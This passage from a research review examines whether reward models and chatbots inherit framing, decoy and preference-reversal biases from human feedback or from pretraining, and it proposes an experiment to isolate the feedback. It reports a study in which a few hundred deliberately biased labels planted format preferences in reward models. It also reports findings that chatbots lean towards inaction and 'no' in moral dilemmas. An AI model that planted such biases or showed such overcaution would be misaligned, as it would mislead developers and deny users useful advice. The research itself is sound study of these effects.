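*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, examines the starting model's influence. It uses the same ten models, with 54 versions of the best and worst questions and a dictionary of words about two kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", relate to individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", relate to relationships. For positive questions, the reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For negative questions, both differences reversed. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

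Consistent values would produce that reversal, since a model that ranks freedom high as the best thing should rank it low as the worst. The rankings did not reverse for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity. The Llama models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma models did for both kinds of question, and the Gemma models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher for both. These words resemble an option that people both choose and reject more often. But one family of models may simply assign a higher probability to such words as answers to any question, as with the familiar words above.

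In the 2025 paper, the ten reward models' rankings differed from one another, and the model each one was trained from, considered on its own, accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how far they differed. Most of this apparent effect disappeared once the analysis included each reward model's place on RewardBench.

A training experiment gives clearer evidence on agency and communion. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical feedback and settings, so the remaining difference came from the starting models. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed for roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing without ever closing.

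More feedback reduced the difference between reward models built from Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues also trained models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, and they estimate that offsetting the difference takes about 100,000 or more. Models built from Qwen, a third starting model, still differed from the other two even with that many comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method deliberately preserves some of the language model's original abilities. Christian and colleagues' method, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, may also have preserved more of the starting model than full training would.

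The language models showed the same preferences before they were turned into reward models. When prompted for the greatest thing ever, the Llama model gave relatively high probabilities to agency words, and the Gemma model to communion words. This difference appeared in both the instruction-trained versions and the original base models, so it existed before any human feedback.

These results concern values, and the paper does not test where the uneven sensitivity to positive and negative words came from. But the experiment kept the feedback constant and varied the starting model, so the results show that a bias in a reward model is not by itself evidence that the bias came from raters. Testing what raters contribute requires keeping the starting model constant and varying the feedback.

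### Random errors in the feedback

Two other studies do vary the feedback, although neither involves framing. One is a separate experiment by Wu, whose participants often failed to notice that an answer they chose had been replaced. Wu randomly swapped the winner and loser in 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic, then trained reward models on them. The models had either 86 million or 2 billion parameters.

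Wu measured the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in a set of unaltered comparisons. The gap halved when 16.3 percent of the smaller model's training labels were wrong, and when 32.6 percent of the larger model's were. Accuracy, meaning how often a model gave the chosen answer the higher score, changed little. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 with 30 percent.

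The Bradley–Terry model explains why the two measures differ. Suppose raters prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap in scores of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. If someone swaps 22 percent of the labels at random, A's share of wins becomes

(0.8 × 0.78) + (0.2 × 0.22) = 0.668

and the gap falls to log(0.668 / 0.332) = 0.70, about half of what it was. A is still ahead, though, and stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it changes little.

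Wu warns that developers' usual check would miss the damage, which is partly right. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the smaller model's ranking changed for 11 percent of the test pairs, but accuracy fell by less than a point because almost as many pairs went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of those rankings might have changed anyway, since any change in the training data can flip a close pair. Anthropic's researchers and raters also agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons, so the labels were noisy before any were swapped.

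Randomly swapping 30 percent of the labels made them less informative about quality and raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29. Random errors can therefore strengthen an existing bias, even though they favour no particular answer.

The choice of pairs also mattered. Wu again swapped 30 percent of the labels, but chose either the pairs with the largest score gaps or those with the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, the ranking changed for 23 percent of test pairs when the clear pairs were swapped and 40 percent when the close ones were.

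Wu attributes this to the model learning disproportionately from close pairs. That explanation needs a separate test, because the Bradley–Terry loss is largest for pairs that a model confidently gets wrong, which might suggest that swapping the labels on clear pairs would do more damage. If the result holds, it matters for preference reversals, since raters who contradict themselves tend to do so on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while real raters would still get many close pairs right.

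### Errors that lean in one direction

Far fewer errors may be enough to change what a reward model prefers when they favour one kind of answer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed answers containing bold text or lists from a set of AI-labelled comparisons, then added a small number of new pairs in which the answers differed only in format and the label always favoured the one with bold text or a list. They trained reward models on the mixture and tested them on 200 pairs for each format, where an unbiased model would favour the formatted version about half the time.

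| Share of biased pairs added | Favoured bold text | Favoured lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

*Separate reward models for each format, from Zhang and colleagues.*

A few hundred biased pairs, 0.7 percent of the data, were enough to create a strong preference for either format. In Wu's experiment, randomly swapping 10 percent of the labels had little effect on accuracy. The two studies measured different things, but consistent bias needs far less data than random error does to change a preference.

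The comparison exaggerates the difference because Zhang and colleagues had removed the formatted answers from the rest of the data, leaving nothing to contradict the new pairs. In ordinary feedback, some formatted answers lose because their content is worse, so a few hundred biased labels would probably have less influence. The model in the first row slightly favoured bold text even though its feedback contained none. That preference may have come from its starting model, a version of Llama 3 that often writes in bold.

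Feedback collected in the usual way shows a weaker association between formatting and preference. In about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models, 7.6 percent of preferred answers and 4.5 percent of rejected ones contained bold text. Lists appeared in 39 percent of preferred answers and 32 percent of rejected ones. Better answers may use more formatting, so these figures do not prove that people chose answers for their format.

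Zhang and colleagues also compared one public reward model, FsfairX, with its training data, which consisted of 700,000 comparisons from a mixture of sources:

| Feature | In preferred answers | In rejected answers | Reward model favoured the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 15.0% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
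| Exclamation marks | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

*From Zhang and colleagues.*

The model favoured each feature that was more common in preferred answers and disfavoured each one more common in rejected answers. Some small differences in the data went with very strong preferences in the model. We would expect this pattern if the model inherited its preferences from feedback, but it is only a correlation in one model. A second model, Zephyr, fits the pattern less well. It favoured exclamation marks 72 percent of the time, although they were slightly less common in the preferred answers in its training data than in the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr's preferences as consistent with the data, but their figures for exclamation marks contradict this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also traces such biases to training data, and reports that the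 reward models and AI judges it tested preferred the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time.

The way preferences are collected may affect how much of this bias enters the data. GPT-4 labeled two of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. In one, it gave an overall preference between two answers, and bold text appeared in 43 percent of the preferred answers and 17 percent of the rejected ones. In the other, it scored answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and bold text appeared in 3.2 percent of the preferred answers and 2.6 percent of the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring specific qualities reduces the influence of format. But the two datasets contain different answers from different models, and in both, preferred answers were about 1.24 times as likely as rejected ones to contain a list. To test the idea properly,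 researchers would need to collect GPT-4's judgments of the same answers by both methods and train a reward model on each set of labels.

When Zhang and colleagues trained language models on scores from the reward models they had planted biases in, the language models began to use more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training than when it scored a single batch at the start, because the language model could keep moving towards the formats that scored highest.

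## Do finished language models reverse their preferences, and does human feedback cause it?

A finished model is the language model that users interact with after all its training. Unlike a standard reward model, it can answer the same question in several forms. A tester can ask it to choose between two options, then ask it in separate conversations to put a price on each.

A 2026 experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way. It used 28 pairs of bets like those that Lichtenstein and Slovic gave their students, each with a safer bet and a riskier one that had a bigger prize. In some pairs the two bets were worth about the same on average, and in others one was worth slightly more. Each model received three unconnected requests about a pair: choose a bet, name a selling price for the safer one, and name a selling price for the riskier one.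 The experiment also included eight extra pairs as a check, and it repeated every request ten times for each combination of three prompt formats and two reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

The models often chose the safer bet and put a higher price on the riskier one, as the students had. To measure this, let c be the share of choices that favour the safer bet. Let v be the share of price comparisons in which the safer bet gets the higher price, counting a tie as half. The chance that a random choice and a random pair of prices disagree is then

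inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term is the classic reversal, and the second is its opposite. Suppose a model chooses the safer bet 80 percent of the time, prices it higher 30 percent of the time, and gives equal prices 10 percent of the time. Then c is 0.8, v is 0.35, and the inconsistency is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

A model that answered at random would also score 0.5 on this measure, without any real contradiction in its preferences. A second figure, the difference between c and v, distinguishes the two cases. It is the smallest inconsistency that the two shares allow, which is 0.45 in the example and zero for the random model.

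| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest inconsistency the answers allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

*Averages across the four models, for neutral prompts that gave probabilities as decimals.*

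Random variation cannot explain most of the inconsistency. About four fifths of it was in the classic direction at both settings, and most of it remains even with the most favourable pairing of choices and prices.

More reasoning reduced total inconsistency by 17.7 points, but the smallest possible inconsistency fell by only 7.1 points. The rest of the improvement came from answers that varied less between calls. Every model became more consistent at its highest reasoning setting, with Claude improving most and GPT-5.5 least. Visible answers were about ten times longer on average at the highest settings, but Gemini improved without writing longer ones, so length doesn't fully explain the improvement. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares the risky choices of 20 models and also finds a contrast between reasoning and conversational models.

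In the eight extra pairs, where one bet was clearly better than the other, the models seldom contradicted themselves, so they could compare bets competently. Contradictions arose mostly when one bet had the higher probability of winning and the other had the larger prize.

Human rates are also high. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports the same pattern in newer experiments, where people chose low-risk lotteries well over half the time but gave high-risk lotteries higher values on average. The effect therefore runs in the same direction in people and models, but the sizes are not directly comparable. The student figure counts only pairs where the student chose the safer bet, and it compares each student's choices with that student's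 own prices. The model figures cover all pairs and combine answers from separate calls.

The models may give too much weight to the prize when naming a price, as Lichtenstein and Slovic thought their students did. The models may also have learned the pattern from accounts of the original experiments. All four were finished models, so the experiment cannot show which stage of training produced the effect.

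### Amounts rated alone and together

The betting experiment changed both the kind of answer and whether the options appeared together, but Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, kept the rating scale the same and changed what else the model could see. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The ratings show how models connect amounts of money with words about feelings. They are not evidence that the models feel anything.

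In separate evaluation, each amount had its own prompt, while in joint evaluation one prompt listed all the amounts. A third condition, called memory, presented the amounts one at a time but included the model's earlier ratings in the prompt. This condition resembles that of a rater who has already scored many answers.

Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve to the ratings, with separate values for gains and losses:

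strength of rating = β × (amount)^ρ

The exponent ρ measures how strongly the rating depends on the amount of money. When ρ is 1, doubling the money doubles the rating, and when ρ is near 0, the rating hardly changes with the amount.

| Condition | ρ for gambling | ρ for stock trading |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| Memory | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| Joint evaluation | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

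*Approximate ranges for GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, from Marks and Vollberg. The stock-trading task used percentage changes in price instead of pounds.*

A tenfold increase in a prize raises the rating by only 58 percent with an exponent of 0.2, but makes it about nine and a half times as high with an exponent of 0.98. The models could read each amount, but it had little effect on their ratings until they had other amounts to compare it with. Similarly, the exam scores in Hsee's study hardly affected students' ratings until the students knew the average or the range.

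The shift towards a straight line is in the same direction as in people, but the models' curves in separate evaluation were much flatter than a standard human estimate of 0.88. That estimate, however, comes from choices rather than ratings. People in the same kind of rating task feel about equally strongly about gains and losses, whereas eight of the nine finished models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated gains of £6 or more at the top of the scale but losses of that size only about halfway to the bottom. In joint evaluation of the gambling amounts, this imbalance disappeared for GPT-5 nano and slightly reversed for Kimi.

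The amounts differed in only one quality, so the study could not produce a preference reversal, but it found the change in weights that could lead to one.

The ratings also conflicted with the models' choices. In the stock-trading task, both models rated a 1 percent rise more strongly than a 1 percent fall when each was shown separately. Those ratings imply that an equal chance of either should be attractive, yet the models usually declined gambles that were worth nothing on average. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always puts outcomes side by side, and that rating outcomes side by side also reduces the imbalance. The conflict could therefore come from judging outcomes separately in one case and together in the other, even if the models have no separate sets of values for feelings and decisions.

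Only two models completed all three conditions. Joint evaluation also required a list of ratings in one response, which might encourage a model to spread its ratings across the scale. In the memory condition, models gave one rating at a time, and their ratings still moved in the same direction as in joint evaluation. Comparison is therefore the more likely cause of the shift, although longer prompts could have contributed.

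Marks and Vollberg also tested one base model, Llama 3.1 405B. In separate evaluation, its exponent was about 0.07 and it rated gains more strongly than losses, so neither feature requires human feedback. This evidence is preliminary because the provider withdrew the model before they could test it with their corrected prompts. They also never tested it in joint evaluation, so it is unclear whether a base model's ratings would become more linear in the same way.

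### An early framing effect

Framing effects appeared in language models before ChatGPT existed. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, gave Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to GPT-3, an OpenAI model now long out of date. They made 704 prompts by varying the number of people at risk, the fraction that the certain option would save, and the order and labels of the options.

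| Fraction saved for certain | Chose the gamble, options described as lives saved | Chose the gamble, options described as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 11.3% | 60.0% |
| Half | 21.9% | 46.9% |
| More than half | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| People in the original study (one third) | 28% | 78% |

*From Jones and Steinhardt.*

GPT-3's framing effect was about as large as people's for fractions below one half, and much smaller above it.

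The version they tested, which they call "davinci-002", may not have been a base model. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) lists a model with that name as trained on instructions but not with reinforcement learning from human feedback. If it is the same model, the result shows that a framing effect can exist before that stage, but not that it was already there after pretraining.

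Newer models still show such effects. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for several biases, including framing, and found answers consistent with the biases in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases.

### Decoys for people and AI judges

A decoy is an inferior option that changes how people judge the others. A mid-range phone at $599 can make a premium phone at $600 look like a bargain, even if nobody buys the mid-range one. Decoys matter for human feedback because raters often see several answers together, some of them poor.

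Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, tested whether people and AI judges find an article containing misinformation more credible when it appears with a decoy, an article whose misinformation is more obvious. The study had 540 people and nine AI judges rate the credibility of articles about three COVID-19 treatments on a five-point scale. Each set contained a correct article, the target article with misinformation, and either a decoy or an ordinary article.

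On average, the decoy did not significantly change people's ratings of the target for any of the three treatments, but some subgroups did respond. Among people who opened the decoy first, the target's rating rose from 3.95 to 4.44 for one treatment. Among people with no prior knowledge of another treatment, it fell from 3.97 to 3.40. With so many subgroups and effects in both directions, these subgroup results are weak evidence.

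The AI judges responded to the decoy more often when their prompts included earlier searches and their own earlier ratings. Across seven of the models, the decoy significantly raised the target's rating in 12 of 21 tests and lowered it in three. This count excludes the other two models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, because their printed averages largely repeat those of a Llama model and do not fit their own test statistics.

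When the prompts omitted the earlier searches, the decoy raised the target's rating in only five of the 21 tests and lowered it in six. The three articles still appeared together, so evaluation was still joint, but the prompts no longer included the judges' previous ratings. Including previous ratings had also changed the ratings of money in the memory condition.

Liu and He conclude that AI judges are more widely vulnerable to decoys than people. The comparison favours that result because the models always received the decoy's full text, while some people never opened it. Each model also judged the same articles 45 times. This repetition shows that an effect is stable for those articles, but gives little evidence about whether it would appear with others. When the decoy was present, the models found the misinformation more credible but still gave the correct article the highest average rating.

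### Four possible sources

At least four things could produce these effects in a finished model. The text used in pretraining records many inconsistent human judgements. Instruction examples, which show a model how to respond to requests, may contain more of them. Preference feedback could teach the model to produce whatever raters favoured when they were asked in one particular way. Finally, the model may repeat the results of famous experiments described in its training text, but this would produce the effects only in problems recognisably like those in the experiments.

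| Possible source | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Human text | Similar models pretrained on different text, with identical later training |
| Instruction examples | One base model trained on different sets of examples |
| Preference feedback | One instruction-trained model before and after feedback |
| Knowledge of the experiments | Famous problems and unfamiliar ones with the same structure |

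Comparing a base model with its finished version is easier, but it only separates pretraining from everything that came later.

### Base models and their trained versions

Itzhak and colleagues made this comparison for three families of models. Two of their tests concern preferences. In the decoy test, they offered two products, then added a third that was clearly worse than one of them. In the certainty test, they looked for an excessive preference for a guaranteed prize. For example, they offered a choice between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000, then multiplied both chances by four, which made the $3,000 certain. People tend to choose the $4,000 gamble from the first pair and the certain $3,000 from the second.

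The bias score is the share of answers that favour the target option in the version designed to trigger the bias, minus the share in the control version. A score of 1 means the largest possible shift in the direction of the human bias, 0 means no shift, and a negative score means a shift the other way.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Certainty effect | Decoy near the cheaper product | Decoy near the dearer product |
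|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | 0.67 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral | None | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

*From Itzhak and colleagues.*

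The certainty effect was stronger in every trained model than in its base model, although the increase for T5 was not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed. Flan-T5 nearly always chose the more expensive product without a decoy, so adding one could hardly increase that choice. Trained models also had higher bias scores on a third test, which measures whether models accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable, but that test concerns logic rather than preference.

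A base model can score low on bias without having consistent preferences. In the decoy test, GPT-3 DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, whatever that option was. Because it hardly used the contents of the question, those contents could not bias its answers much.

Itzhak and colleagues added a few examples of the question format to the base Mistral model's prompt, using arbitrary choices such as a white or a black shirt. The model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-trained version's original score. The base model therefore already had the tendency, and instruction training may mainly have helped it respond to the question. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so this explanation may not apply to them.

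Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found biases that seem to come from later training. They first compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 490 people, they found that the models other than GPT-4o also tended to answer "no".

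The tendency to say no is a framing effect because rewording a question can reverse the model's advice. For example, a model could answer no to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" Cheung and colleagues did not find this tendency in people. They also compared models with and without fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining, and concluded that the biases probably arise when developers tune models to be chatbots.

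People do not share the bias towards "no", so the models cannot simply have copied it from human decisions. Human feedback could still have caused it, because raters might prefer a chatbot that gives cautious advice even if they would act differently themselves. Training on instruction examples with many refusals could have the same effect. Comparing base and chatbot versions cannot show which explanation is right.

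### Swapping the instruction examples

A later experiment separates the effect of the base model from that of the instruction examples. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of examples: Tulu-2, which is mostly conversations with an assistant, and Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. They ran each of the four combinations three times with different random settings, then measured 32 biases.

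If the examples determined the biases, models trained on the same examples should resemble one another. If the base model mattered more, models should resemble others built on the same base. The framing scores fit the second prediction well:

| Base model | Retrained on Tulu-2 | Retrained on Flan | Original instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 (Tulu-2) |
| T5 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.44 (Flan) |

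*Framing scores from Itzhak and colleagues. The retrained scores are averages of three runs.*

Changing the examples moved the average score by at most 0.05, while changing the base model moved it by at least 0.36. But the last column makes this result less certain. The original T5 had a framing score of 0.44, four times that of the version retrained on the same kind of examples. It was also higher than the original OLMo's score, which reverses the order of the two base models.

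The difference may come from how much training each version received. To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and they used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Lighter training leaves more of the base model's behavior in place. Across all the biases, the retrained models' average scores correlated at only 0.49 with those of the original OLMo version and 0.59 with those of the original T5 version.

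A second comparison partly answers this objection. Itzhak and colleagues examined six models that other groups had fully trained from Llama 2 or Mistral, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of examples. Here too, models with the same base resembled each other more than models trained on the same examples did.

The base model was a better predictor than the training examples, but it left a lot of variation. One measure of grouping runs from −1 to 1, with higher values when models resemble their own group more than the other group. Grouping the OLMo and T5 models by base gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping them by examples and 0.014 for grouping them at random. Chance in training accounted for some of the remaining variation. Three runs of T5 on the same Flan examples gave framing scores of −0.06, 0.09 and 0.29.

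In the first paper, most biases became visible only after instruction training, while in the second, the base model mainly determined which biases appeared. Both results make sense if pretraining creates a tendency that later training brings out. Itzhak and colleagues call this tendency a latent bias, but they inferred it from the finished models' answers rather than observing it directly.

The swap also cannot show that human text causes the biases. OLMo and T5 differ in both design and pretraining data, and either could explain why their biases differ. Llama and Gemma's influence on the reward models built from them could likewise come from either.

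### Recognising a famous experiment

The training data of modern models probably includes many descriptions of preference reversals and the disease problem. A model that recognises either could reproduce the inconsistent answers people typically give, even if it would handle an unfamiliar decision consistently.

Changing the numbers in a well-known problem only partly tests whether a model is recalling it. GPT-3's framing effect persisted across many population sizes and fractions, although the disease story stayed the same. The 2026 betting experiment used new pairs of bets, but anyone who knew the original would recognise the structure.

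Varying the subject matter of the scenarios is a stronger test. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports much larger framing effects in military scenarios than in civilian ones. A general tendency to reverse choices when gains are reworded as losses would not explain that difference. The models may instead have learned how people write about particular kinds of decisions.

Some of the effects also contradict textbook findings, which would not happen if the models were only repeating famous results. The best-known finding about gains and losses is that losses matter more to people, yet most models that rated winning and losing money gave the gains stronger ratings. The models' tendency to say no in moral dilemmas does not match people's behaviour either.

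An invented bias would help to isolate the effect of knowing about human behaviour. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), the prompt describes two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and people who prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, with three similar examples. The model then makes choices between a lottery and a safe option. Another version of the prompt reverses the currencies, so the test can separate a preference for one currency from a general dislike of risk. No model could have seen this bias in its training data, so a model that gives up money to get the favoured currency must have adopted the preference from the description alone.

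### The evidence on preference feedback

Only one of these comparisons was designed to isolate the effect of human feedback. According to Itzhak and colleagues, DaVinci-002 received instruction training, and DaVinci-003 also received reinforcement learning from human feedback. DaVinci-003 had higher bias scores on all five measures, and its certainty effect was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for DaVinci-002. They conclude that human feedback can amplify biases.

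That conclusion rests on two models whose full training details OpenAI has not published. DaVinci-003 may differ from its predecessor in other ways, including its instruction examples. GPT-4 was also trained on human feedback, but when both models saw one example of the question format, its certainty score was 0.20, compared with 0.43 for DaVinci-003. On the test with a decoy near the more expensive product, GPT-4 scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.00. Either human feedback does not push every bias in the same direction, or other differences between the models outweigh its effect.

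The swapping experiment does not fill this gap, because its training used instruction examples and no preference feedback. Feedback could still have influenced some of the models indirectly. ShareGPT contains conversations with ChatGPT, so models trained on it may reproduce tendencies that ChatGPT acquired from raters. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that little research has explored how instruction training and human feedback influence models' attitudes to risk.

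Deliberately biased labels can make a model favour bold text or lists, so feedback can create a bias. That does not show that ordinary raters cause models to reverse their preferences between choosing and pricing. The clearest demonstration of such reversals is strong evidence that they occur in finished models. But it included no base models, and none of its comparisons varied the feedback, so it provides no evidence about whether the models learned the reversals from raters.

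## How could an inherited reversal be measured?

Researchers would need three results to show that a model inherited a reversal from its raters. First, the raters' preferences must shift in a predictable direction when the way they are asked changes. Second, the trained model must lean the same way, including on answers that no rater has judged. Third, that lean must shrink or disappear when researchers change how they collect the feedback but keep the base model, the answers and the training settings fixed. Without the third result, the lean could come from pretraining, as some of the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models did.

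A standard reward model cannot itself reverse its preference between joint and separate evaluation. It leans the same way as human raters if it gives the higher score to the option preferred by the raters who supplied its training data, whether those raters saw the options together or separately.

### Separating a reversal from noise

Raters contradict themselves even when the question stays the same, so a raw count of contradictions overstates the effect of changing the method. Excess reversal subtracts that background:

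excess reversal = (disagreement between two methods) − (disagreement when one method is repeated)

Net direction records which way preferences move. It applies to pairs in which one option is better on an attribute that is hard to judge alone:

net direction = (share choosing that option in joint evaluation) − (share rating it higher in separate evaluation)

Suppose answer A is more accurate, answer B is more polished, and accuracy is harder to judge than polish when an answer is seen alone. When raters see the two answers side by side, 70 percent prefer A. When they see one answer at a time, A gets the higher score 40 percent of the time. The net direction is the difference between these rates, 70 − 40 = 30 points.

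If joint evaluation favors one option 70 percent of the time and separate evaluation favors it 40 percent of the time, a joint verdict and a separate verdict would disagree (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 54 percent of the time. Two joint verdicts would disagree 42 percent of the time, and two separate verdicts 48 percent. These two same-method rates average 45 percent, so the excess reversal is 54 − 45 = 9 percentage points.

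That 9 percent is the square of the 30 percent shift, and the same relationship holds for any pair. If A wins with probability p under one method and q under the other, and the verdicts are independent, then

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

Across many pairs, excess reversal is therefore the average squared shift, while net direction is the average shift with its sign.

| Invented data | Joint | Separate | Net direction | Excess reversal |
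|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair shifts 30 points towards accuracy | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 9 points |
| Half the pairs shift 30 points each way | 55% | 55% | 0 | 9 points |
| Every pair shifts 10 points towards accuracy | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 1 point |

Excess reversal can detect shifts in opposite directions, which net direction misses because they cancel out. But it barely registers a modest shift, even one that changes the majority answer. Net direction is the better test of the evaluability hypothesis, which predicts a shift in a particular direction.

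The baseline for how often repeated verdicts match has to come from comparable verdicts. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students in a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers. Each student scored answers individually from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers in a pair. The same student's verdicts under the two methods matched 60 percent of the time. Verdicts from two different students using the same method matched 54 percent of the time for scores and 59 percent for choices.

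Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two methods may measure different things. Their data cannot settle this, because disagreement between people includes differences of taste that disagreement between methods does not. Subtracting the disagreement between people from the disagreement between methods would give a negative excess reversal, of about −3.5 points. They lack a measure of how often one person gives different answers when asked twice by the same method. The test of consistency over time that Ghafouri and colleagues propose would supply it.

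*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people repeated comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, but the team tested models only on pairs where people had a strong preference. A study of reversals would have to keep the close pairs, because a change of method is most likely to change the winner there.

### An experiment that would isolate the feedback

The following design would test whether a reward model inherits a shift caused by evaluability:

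1. Write pairs of answers of equal length, in which one answer is more accurate and the other more polished. Vary the size of both gaps. Add some pairs in which one answer is better on both qualities, so that a model can still learn that each counts.
2. Ask a separate group of people how well they can judge each quality in a single answer. Their replies determine the predicted direction before the main study begins.
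3. Assign raters at random to joint or separate evaluation, with the same instructions and the same scale from 1 to 7. Raters in the separate group see only one answer from each pair. Further random groups repeat each method to supply the baseline.
4. Turn both sets of scores into comparisons. Train several reward models on each set, starting from one base model and using identical settings.
5. Train control models on the same pairs with balanced labels, so that the accurate answer wins exactly half of the contests between accuracy and polish.
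6. Have every model score new pairs, and compare how often each one ranks the accurate answer first.

Both groups use the same scale, so they differ only in whether they see the second answer. Balanced labels do not train a reward model to favour either quality, so the control shows what the starting model contributes.

If raters find accuracy harder to judge when they see only one answer, the models trained on joint evaluation should rank the accurate answer first more often than those trained on separate evaluation. Researchers could add a fifth group of raters who also see one answer at a time but are told how many errors such answers usually contain. Hsee did something similar when he told some students the normal range of distortion for CD changers. If this information brought both the raters and their reward model closer to the joint results, evaluability would be the likely cause of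 the reversal.

The answers could be modelled on those of Tripathi and colleagues, who used a computer program to confirm which formatting rules each answer broke, so nobody had to judge compliance, and made only the flawed answers more assertive. This experiment would need planted factual errors instead, because formatting rules are easy to check in a single answer. The Tripathi results also show why step 2 is necessary. Style had more influence when the AI judges compared answers than when they judged each one alone, so a researcher who assumed that style is easy to judge alone would have predicted the wrong direction.

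### How many judgements it would take

Suppose the accurate answer wins 55 percent of the time in joint evaluation and 45 percent in separate evaluation. The number of independent verdicts needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.55 × 0.45) + (0.45 × 0.55)] / (0.55 − 0.45)² ≈ 390

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size. Detecting a shift from 60 to 40 percent would take about 95 verdicts per condition, while a shift from 52 to 48 percent would take about 2,450. Excess reversal is far harder to detect. With rates of 55 and 45 percent, it is 1 percentage point, and finding it would take roughly 39,000 pairs of verdicts in each group.

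In separate evaluation, each verdict requires two ratings, so 390 verdicts require 780 ratings. Verdicts from the same rater are also not fully independent, which increases the number needed. If each rater gave 20 verdicts with a correlation of 0.05 between them, that number would rise by a factor of 1 + (19 × 0.05) = 1.95, to about 760 verdicts per condition.

Bansal and colleagues paid about $1,000 for 6,000 judgements on Mechanical Turk, or about 17 cents each. At that rate, 760 comparisons and 1,520 ratings would cost less than $400, although specialists would charge far more.

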